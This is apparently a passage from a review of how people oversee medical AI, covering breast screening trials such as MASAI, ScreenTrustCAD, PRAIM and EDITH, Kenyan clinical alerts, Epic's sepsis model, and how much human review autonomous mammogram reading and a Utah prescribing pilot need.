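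People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers who searched images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect in radiologists in 2013. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during screening, but 12% of the same cancers when they read the 100 cases together.

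This evidence supports the idea that triage could make radiologists better at finding cancer, though it might also cause more false alarms. Auditing the cases a model has cleared is much harder. Cancers were so rare in the unread examinations of the large Norwegian replay that an auditor could read for weeks without encountering one, and might then miss it when it appeared. A programme could mix in old examinations with known cancers to keep the auditor alert and measure how many she misses.

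### When every case is hard

Good deferral leaves reviewers with mostly difficult cases, on which the model's advice is often worst. Sivaraman and colleagues' model seemed to choose better treatments than the original doctors across 6,928 patients, but this advantage disappeared in some groups of complex patients. Many of the cases that the model gets wrong are also hard for people. In the wildlife experiment, people who did not see the prediction correctly classified 66.3% of the photos that the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong.

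A deferral notice may also stop working if it appears on every case. Bondi and colleagues think the notice helped because people concentrated harder on photos they expected to be difficult. But each participant saw it on only half of the photos, although the model had deferred all of them. Participants may have concentrated harder on the photos with the notice partly by concentrating less on the rest. A moderator who sees only deferred comments can't give every one more attention than usual.

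A platform could add some easier comments with known answers to the queue, which would give moderators a rest and let the platform check their accuracy. These comments would take review capacity away from others, and none of these experiments tested whether the benefit justifies that.

### Rules for designing a request

The experiments support the following rules, some with much more evidence than others. A platform would need to test all of them on its own moderators.

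| Rule | Who took part |
|---|---|
| For a single yes-or-no question, say that the model has deferred and hide its prediction. | Lay participants (Bondi and colleagues) |
| If the model defers on only part of a case, check whether people now miss more problems in that part. | Clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) |
| Let people judge first if the model is often wrong about the cases they receive. | 19 veterinary radiologists (Fogliato and colleagues) and lay participants, with mixed results |
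| Keep lists of possible answers short, and let their length vary with the model's doubt. | Lay participants (Cresswell and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) |
| Build the lists from past cases like those the reviewer will receive. | Nobody; this follows from the mathematics |
| If an answer can be partly right, offer one recommendation that people can adjust. | Physicians (Sivaraman and colleagues) |
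| Do not rely on explanations to expose a bad model. | Clinicians |
| Ask for a missing fact if it would help the model more than a second opinion would. | Nobody; the expert was simulated (Pugnana and colleagues) |
| Limit the number of alerts. | Clinicians, in observational studies |
| Mix known positive cases into work where targets are rare. | Nobody, although radiologists did miss more cancers when cancers were rare |

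## Trials inside breast screening programmes

Laboratory experiments measure how one reader responds to a prediction. A screening programme also has a second reader, a consensus meeting and a rule about who reads which examination, and any of these can affect whether a mistake is corrected. Trials inside working programmes compare whole workflows on women attending screening. The main results come from Sweden and South Korea, and a much larger British trial started in November 2026.

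### MASAI: fewer readings and more cancers found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas, and only examinations with an AI score of 10 had a second reader. Because assignment was random, a large difference in results between the groups is probably due to the workflow.

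The results came out in three analyses, which Sánchez compares. This table combines the detection and workload figures with results from the final analysis by Gommers and colleagues.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
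| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The AI-supported workflow found one more cancer for about every 700 women screened. The ratio of the two detection rates was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier safety analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

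The workload figure follows almost directly from the threshold. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. If 7 of the 100 examinations go to two readers and the rest to one, the total is 107 readings, which is 46% fewer. If the programme had sent another 10 to two readers, the saving would have been about 41%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* does not average the savings from different programmes, because each programme determines its own saving when it sets the threshold.

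The radiologists may have found more cancers with fewer readings because the marks drew their attention to spots they would have overlooked. They may also have searched more carefully when a high score indicated that cancer was more likely, as the experiments on rare targets would suggest. MASAI tested the scores, marks and triage as a package, so it can't separate these effects. It also had no group in which the model decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists and the model achieved complementarity.

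### What "non-inferior" means

Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, which could have led to more missed cancers. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, and its main purpose was to rule out a serious increase in that rate. This kind of trial, called a non-inferiority trial, is designed to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Researchers usually use this design when the new method has some other advantage, such as needing less work.

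The MASAI researchers set the margin at 20%. They divided the interval cancer rate in the AI group by the rate in the other group and got 0.88. They also calculated a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The new workflow counts as non-inferior if the whole range is below 1.20. The other rows in this table are invented for comparison.

| Confidence interval for the ratio | Conclusion |
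|---|---|
| 0.65 to 0.95 | The new workflow leads to fewer interval cancers |
| 0.65 to 1.18 (MASAI) | It is non-inferior, but may lead to fewer or more |
| 0.80 to 1.35 | The trial has not settled the question |
| 1.25 to 1.60 | It is worse by more than the margin |

MASAI passed by a small distance. With a margin of 15%, the same data would not have established non-inferiority.

Choosing the margin is a value judgment. At the Swedish rate, a 20% increase in interval cancers would mean one extra case for about every 2,800 women screened. People would disagree about whether to accept that risk to free nearly half of the radiologists' reading time.

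### "12% fewer interval cancers"

There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports this as 12% fewer, which correctly describes the counts. Other accounts present the difference as an effect of the software. Allegretto writes in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI support "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%", and Hall (2026) writes of "significant decreases" in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval*.

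The trial did not show a decrease in interval cancers. If they were equally common under both workflows, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about four trials out of ten. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The same caution applies to comparisons of cancer types. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 27% fewer than the 59 in the other group. A rough calculation suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, not as statistical tests.

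A real reduction in interval cancers is still plausible. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish study that ran a model on the mammograms taken before 429 interval cancers were diagnosed. The model located enough of the cancers to cut the interval cancer rate by an estimated 11% if the programme recalled 4% of women, whereas MASAI recalled only about 2%. MASAI was also far too small to confirm a reduction of about this size, because a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

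Even a perfect reader could not prevent every interval cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who knew the diagnosis reviewed the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers and classified 19 of the 46 cases (41%) as truly negative. Some of these tumours had probably grown since the screening, and others may have been hidden by dense tissue.

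### The extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Based on the detection rates and about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 64 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed a year or two earlier, which may or may not have improved their prognosis. Some of the difference could be due to chance. The rest may be overdiagnosis, the finding of cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. A woman with such a cancer can go through surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without benefit.

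The rise in sensitivity doesn't rule this out. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises it. If all 75 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78.5%.

Doctors worry most about overdiagnosis of in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The trial found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, and Lund University describes the additional cancers as mostly small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis, though small invasive cancers can also be harmless. The in-situ result is weak evidence, because only 7 of the 82 interval cancers in one group and 4 of the 93 in the other were in situ.

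Researchers could follow both groups through later screening rounds. If AI support only brought diagnoses forward, the double-reading group should catch up, while a lasting gap would point to overdiagnosis. But many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening. If radiologists read the double-reading group's next mammograms with AI support, they will find harmless cancers there too, and the gap will close even if AI support causes overdiagnosis.

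None of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", but the trial did not establish that this rate fell.

### ScreenTrustCAD: replacing one radiologist, or both

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study by Karin Dembrower and colleagues, the model was an independent third reader, and an examination flagged by any of the three readers went to the consensus conference. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have caught. Because this paired design compares the combinations on the same women, differences between groups of women can't distort the comparison.

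For every 100 cancers found through double reading by two radiologists, one radiologist with the model found 104 (confidence interval 100 to 109), and the model alone found 98 (93 to 104). Both results met the study's standard for non-inferiority. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that replacing one radiologist with the model also reduced false positives, and quotes the senior researcher, Fredrik Strand, as saying that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads".

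In this study, the model alone found about as many cancers as two specialists who read every examination. This seriously weakens one argument for human review, that a person must look at every image because the model would otherwise miss too many cancers.

A radiologist and the model together found about 6% more cancers than the model alone. This is partly because a single flag was enough to send a case to the conference. Under that rule, another reader can only add to the cancers found, but also makes the list of cases to discuss longer.

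The label "AI alone" is also misleading. The model replaced the two initial readers, but radiologists at the consensus conference still decided which of the women it flagged to recall. This is a form of deferral, so the study supports standalone use only for the examinations that the model does not flag.

### What the consensus meeting added

The conference matters because most of a model's flags are false. In the Norwegian data, if a programme recalled every woman with the highest Transpara score for further tests, it would recall about 17 women without a screen-detected cancer for each woman with one.

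*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* shows both the benefit and the drawback of this last human step. The researchers took stored examinations of 50,000 women from two British screening centres and replaced the second reader with a model. When a case needed arbitration, the British equivalent of the conference, they had human readers settle it instead of assuming the outcome. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 examinations.

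After arbitration, the workflow with the model was non-inferior to two human readers in sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5%. The arbitrators corrected many of the model's false recalls, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer was found later, between screenings or at the next round. Any programme that gives people the final decision will reject some of the model's correct warnings, because arbitrators can't always tell them from the false ones. The paper suggests that better explanations might help, although heat maps did little to help clinicians recognise a biased model in the earlier experiment.

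ScreenTrustCAD leaves open how radiologists in a conference would judge cases if the model did all the first readings. In the study, they also discussed cases that radiologists had flagged. If every case came from the model and most were false alarms, the radiologists might become quicker to dismiss the model's cases. They would also get much less practice with ordinary mammograms.

### AI-STREAM: one reader in Korea

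In South Korea's national programme, a single radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader for a model to replace. The AI-STREAM study compared radiologists' readings with and without a model's support. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 5.01 without it, which is 13.8% more, or one extra cancer for about every 1,450 women. The recall rate did not change significantly.

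This is encouraging for countries that can't afford double reading. But the study had no double-reading group, so it can't show whether one radiologist with a model does as well as two radiologists working without it. Like MASAI, it doesn't establish how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

### Why an average of these trials misleads

Each study used the model for a different task, which is a reason not to combine the results into one estimate of AI's effect on screening.

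| Workflow | Compared with | Ratio of cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI: model chooses one or two readers and marks images | Two radiologists | 1.29 |
| ScreenTrustCAD: model replaces one reader | Two radiologists | 1.04 |
| ScreenTrustCAD: model replaces both first readers | Two radiologists | 0.98 |
| AI-STREAM: model supports the only reader | One radiologist | 1.14 |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculated an average of 1.13 across the three studies, using the version of ScreenTrustCAD with one radiologist. No programme should expect a 13% gain on that basis, because the average combines results from three different workflows. Korean clinics have no second reader to replace, and Swedish clinics, which use double reading, would learn little from a comparison with single reading. The average is also less precise than any of the table's comparisons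 with double reading, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.55.

Pooling more studies can make an average look precise without making it more useful. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million examinations and found a detection ratio of 1.01 (interval 0.96 to 1.07). This average suggests that AI makes no difference to detection, but the one randomised trial found a 29% increase.

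The pool mixes prospective studies with replays of old examinations. The replays may not credit the model with cancers that it alone flagged, which could pull the average towards 1. A programme would do better to look for the study whose reading system most resembles its own.

### How far the results carry

MASAI tested one product in one country. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial also used one type of X-ray machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience. The researchers did not collect data on ethnicity. A less experienced radiologist might follow the AI's wrong marks more often, as happened in the laboratory experiment on automation bias, and under MASAI's design would usually read the mammogram alone.

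Results can depend very heavily on the AI product and the X-ray equipment. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one British regional programme would have recalled 48.3% of women at the threshold the vendor had set. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray machines. A hospital that buys Transpara and copies the Swedish threshold may therefore not get the Swedish results.

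The trial screened women over 20 months, which may also have been too short a time to reveal changes in the radiologists' behaviour. Radiologists in the study of blood clots in the lungs were still becoming more willing to accept a model's findings in their second year of using it.

A second randomised trial in another country would help with most of these doubts, but none has published results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a search of trial registries in August 2026, which found that randomised trials in Norway (150,000 women), the United States (400,000) and Czechia (8,000) had enrolled women but not published results. One other randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used a model to choose women with normal mammograms for an additional MRI scan. Choosing women this way found about four times as many cancers per 1,000 scans as choosing them by breast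 density. This is good evidence for using a model to decide who needs another test, but it doesn't show how many people should read a mammogram.

### EDITH: what the British trial will decide

On November 23, 2026, researchers from the universities of Cambridge and Warwick announced the start of EDITH, a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening. The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes it as the largest of its kind. Cambridgeshire is the first of about 30 sites, and nearly 700,000 women should eventually take part. ISRCTN's registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), lists the trial's main features.

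Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three workflows:

- Standard reading: two human experts read each mammogram.
- Model as second reader: one expert reads the mammogram, and the model then looks for cancers the expert may have missed.
- Triage: the model rates each mammogram before anyone reads it. One expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read those with a high likelihood, and all of them can see the rating.

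If the readings disagree, one or more human experts arbitrate. In the triage group, a very high score sends the case to arbitration even if the readers see nothing wrong. If a woman opts out, two experts read her images without AI. Women who stay in the trial will not learn which workflow they had, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026).

EDITH tests two possible uses of the model side by side in the same health service, whereas MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD tested them only separately. It also includes several products (five, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*), and each centre uses one of them, chosen at random. Each product is used in about six centres, so a good result could reflect the radiologists there as much as the software. Towards the end, the researchers will therefore compare the products' accuracy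 on stored mammograms from the trial.

The researchers want to know whether each AI workflow finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than standard reading and leads to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They chose the detection target to match MASAI. The target is demanding when the model is the second reader. If standard reading finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 women and the gain is 4%, as in ScreenTrustCAD, the model would add only 0.2 cancers per 1,000.

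Such a result would fail the registered test for detection but could still be valuable, because the programme would find at least as many cancers with fewer human readings. In *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Zhang (2026) writes that the NHS will change its procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current procedure. That condition is easier to meet than the trial's own target, so the cost analysis could matter as much as the number of cancers found.

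The British government's announcement of the EDITH trial, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, presents as fact that AI lets one specialist do the work of two "safely and efficiently", although the trial is meant to test this. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

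At least one expert reads every image in EDITH, so the trial will not test whether a programme can leave some mammograms to the model. Its main results will also not cover interval cancers, which appear before a woman's next screening. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, and the researchers need about three more years to count these cancers. The figures are very unlikely to be ready before late 2031, by which time the manufacturers will probably have replaced the versions on trial.

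## Healthcare systems in routine use

Hospitals and clinics already use AI models in routine care, although trials like EDITH are still running. Records from routine use show what staff do with a model when they aren't following a study protocol, but patients whose care involves the model may differ from those whose care doesn't.

### PRAIM: 463,094 women in Germany

PRAIM is the German study of the Vara viewer, which tags the least suspicious mammograms as normal and warns a radiologist who has judged a very suspicious one to be normal. The study covered 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar.

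The radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before choosing. Some read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. As a result, the AI group had a disproportionate share of easy cases. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on the tag and the radiologists who read them.

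| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the difference in detection and changed the recall rate from 16% higher to slightly lower. The researchers tested the method on a scenario with the same selective reading but in which the software had no effect. The method gave a difference of 0.8%, close to the correct answer of zero. This suggests that it corrects for the selection they knew about, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

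The warnings provide a check that does not depend on comparing the groups. Radiologists saw a warning in 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, and 204 of these women turned out to have cancer. This is about one cancer for every 11 warnings, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which would account for most of the adjusted gain of 1.0. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway, but it is still hard to attribute the whole gain to the adjustment.

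It is less clear whether the women benefited. Detection of in-situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose proportionally less, from 4.8 to 5.2, and that rise could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a bigger concern here than in MASAI, where the extra cancers were mostly invasive. Radiologists rejected about half of the warnings, and only two or three years of follow-up can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer. Vara paid for the study, as MedTech Dive notes.

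A Danish study by Lauritzen and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in 2024, compared about 60,000 women screened in the Copenhagen area before the programme adopted Transpara with about 58,000 screened afterwards. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls fell from 3.1% to 2.5%. Radiologists did a third fewer readings, because only one radiologist read each of the lowest-scoring examinations. Since the groups were defined by screening period, radiologists could not pick easy cases for the AI group, but other changes between the two periods may also have affected the results.

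### Graded alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever she finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the medication. The model's response appears as a green tick, a yellow bell that she can open or ignore, or a red alert with a message that she must acknowledge before going on. She can leave her decision unchanged even after a red alert. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician who credits the tool with alerting her to a child's heart problem, which a specialist then confirmed. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home.

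*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers about 40,000 visits. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic to receive the tool. Independent physicians read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
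|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The raters saw only the notes, which the tool helps to improve. If a clinician always asks about a cough but writes down the answer only because of an alert, the rater records better care even though the care was the same. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

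Raters still found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended with a green tick, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red alert about treatment.

### How the clinicians' response changed

In the first month, the alerts had little effect. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same rate as among clinicians for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterward.

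The same model therefore had very different effects depending on how managers introduced it. A hospital that buys only the software should not expect the later result. Not everyone responded to the coaching, as the clinicians with the most unresolved alerts slipped back towards the end.

Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of visits in which any section's first result was red fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write in the record to avoid alerts. For example, a missing temperature or blood pressure reading triggers a red alert, so recording these routinely would lower the rate without any change in diagnostic skill.

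### A trial that counted patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in the same clinics, run between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 patients (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

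After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate instead favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction could change because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other, so the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

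Experts again preferred the notes of clinicians who used the tool, and these clinicians had much higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the trial found no improvement in antibiotic use for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. This adds to the suspicion that care improves less than the notes suggest. However, only about 2% of patients had treatment failure without the tool, so there were few failures for it to prevent.

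The trial also tested how well clinicians filtered the model's advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 (4%) unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, at least 674 of which involved an alert they had not judged unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians can overrule the tool to protect patients from bad advice, but in these clinics the advice they fully or partly set aside was mostly good. The weak response may be partly because the trial added no incentives to use the tool, unlike the earlier study with its coaching and rankings.

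### Epic's sepsis model

A model can also do much worse in a hospital than its developer's tests suggested. Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record software, sold hospitals a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, the figure Sánchez cites in his review. At the threshold they tested, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis.

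One reason was that the model had learned partly from doctors' actions, such as orders for antibiotics. A patient whose doctor already suspects an infection therefore gets a high score, which looks accurate in a test on old records but gives the doctor no new information. In 2024, another Michigan study found that the model's scores from before doctors began to act on a suspicion of sepsis were about as accurate as guessing.

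Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The company changed the definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The figure of 0.63 therefore describes the version before the overhaul.

Doctors had been reviewing the model's alerts, but this did not reveal how poor it was. A nurse who dismisses a false alarm sees one mistake, and she may never realize that the model missed a case of sepsis. Finding the problem required comparing scores with outcomes for thousands of patients, including those without alerts.

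### Colonoscopy after doctors had grown used to help

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Models can mark suspicious spots on the live video. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI help at four Polish centres, which introduced such a model in late 2021 but did not use it for every examination. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the model was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

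This drop may have causes other than the loss of skill that many news reports described. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the model was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, so the doctors may have had less time for each patient. The mix of patients may also have changed. In the later period, doctors using the model found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. If the model improves detection, as the randomised trials found, something else must have lowered the rate, and it probably affected the unassisted examinations too.

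The doctors might also have kept their skill but concentrated less when no marks appeared on the screen. That would still harm patients whenever the model was switched off, but it would be easier to reverse. Sánchez considers the study an early signal that needs confirmation. A stronger test would randomly assign centres to use the model and have every doctor examine the same recorded videos without help before and after that period. Such a test matters for any workflow that relies on people to take over when the model fails.

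### Mammograms that nobody reads

On September 2, 2026, Vara announced a European certificate that lets its software report a clearly normal mammogram without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must read all remaining examinations. The certificate covers organised screening only, so it does not apply to women who come to a clinic with a lump. A year earlier, Vara had obtained a certificate to use its software as an independent second reader alongside one radiologist.

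Vara cites PRAIM as "an important evidence base" in its press release (VI Partners, *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening*, 2026). In *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026), Constantin makes the main criticism, which is that PRAIM tested something other than the autonomous use that was certified. Radiologists in PRAIM read every examination, including those tagged normal.

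The criticism is correct, but PRAIM is still useful evidence, because radiologists read the tagged examinations and sometimes found cancer.

| | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers found among them | 20 | 25 |
| Examinations per cancer found | about 7,700 | about 4,300 |

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the real study. Recalls would have been 15% lower, and the number of readings would have fallen by 57%.

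This calculation may be slightly too favourable. In the table, radiologists found cancers in tagged examinations almost twice as often when neither of them used the AI viewer. The numbers are small and the women may have differed, but automation bias would also produce this difference. The median reading time in the AI viewer was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for untagged ones without a warning. If the tag made radiologists less careful, the better estimate of the loss is one cancer for every 4,300 unread examinations, or about 130 for every million women screened if 57% of the examinations are unread.

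The calculation also assumes that two radiologists read every remaining examination, but the certificate allows a single reader. A programme that used both permissions at once would have a workflow whose results PRAIM neither measured nor calculated.

The closest test of leaving mammograms unread by radiologists used another product, Transpara. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* describes the design of this prospective study of 31,301 women by Elías-Cabot and colleagues. Each examination went through both standard double reading and a workflow in which Transpara cleared the low-risk cases and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI workflow reduced the number of readings by about 64%. For ordinary mammograms, it found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women but also recalled more women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach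 finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. For three-dimensional mammograms, the detection and recall rates were about the same under both workflows. Radiologists also read the low-risk cases under the standard workflow, which protected those women and allowed the researchers to count the cancers Transpara missed in the cases it cleared.

The type of cancer a model clears matters as well as the number. In a German study of Transpara, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, only four of 115 cancers scored 7 or lower, but three of those four were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and Vara's model may behave differently. But a programme that counted only missed cancers would not detect such a pattern if it were real.

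### What the monitoring can catch

Vara attributes the certificate more to its monitoring system, ATMON, than to the model. Vara says ATMON tracks each site's threshold, X-ray equipment, daily results, cancer detection and recalls. If any of these signals moves outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading everything. The company presents this as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require.

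A system like this should catch sudden changes quickly. If new software on the X-ray machines made the model tag 75% of examinations as normal instead of 57%, the change would be obvious within days.

A slow increase in missed cancers is much harder to detect, because a missed cancer on an unread mammogram looks like any other normal result. A typical PRAIM site screened about 24,000 women a year and found about 150 cancers. If the model began to clear a tenth of those cancers by mistake, the site would find 15 fewer a year. The yearly number varies by about 12 by chance, so the site would need a year or more to be confident that something was wrong. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, would eventually reveal the problem, but some would take two years to appear.

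Radiologists could read a random sample of the cleared examinations, but with only one cancer per 4,300, they would find about two in every 10,000 they read. Pooling results from many sites would help more if the fault affected all of them.

The company does not expect screening programmes to immediately start leaving mammograms unread by doctors. National guidelines would have to allow it, and the European guidelines currently suggest against even replacing two readers with one who has AI support. RT Medical, a company that writes about medical imaging, notes that nobody has published a peer-reviewed study of the certified workflow in live use, and that the certificate doesn't settle who is liable for a missed cancer if no doctor read the mammogram.

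### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that reduces human review of an AI system's prescriptions in stages, *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that month. The system, from the company Nolla Health, issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit and can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

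These numbers are too small to show that serious mistakes are rare. If physicians found none among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they found none among 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%.

High agreement between the physicians and the system in the first stage will show little if the physicians see the proposed prescription and only have to approve it. The comparison would be more informative if they wrote their own prescription for some patients before seeing the system's.

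The size of the weekly sample limits what it can detect. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks 20 a week, she has an 18% chance of seeing at least one mistake in any given week. She would need months to notice that the rate had doubled.

This may be acceptable for acne creams, because a patient whose skin becomes irritated will usually notice within days or weeks and can stop the treatment. The main danger is that a patient has a different condition or a reason to avoid the drug, so the physicians should look especially for those cases instead of relying only on a random sample.

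### Evidence for each reduction in review

The evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake is, how soon anyone would notice it, and whether it can be reversed. A wrongly cleared mammogram may go unnoticed until the cancer has spread. Checking 100 cases and then 500 would be nearly worthless for mammograms, since 500 cleared examinations would probably contain no cancer.

| Change | Evidence that would support it |
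|---|---|
| A person checks after the decision instead of before | Serious mistakes are rare, and staff can reverse them before they do lasting harm |
| A person checks a sample instead of every case | The sample is large enough to reveal an increase in mistakes in time |
| One radiologist reads a mammogram instead of two | A randomised trial finds no important increase in interval cancers |
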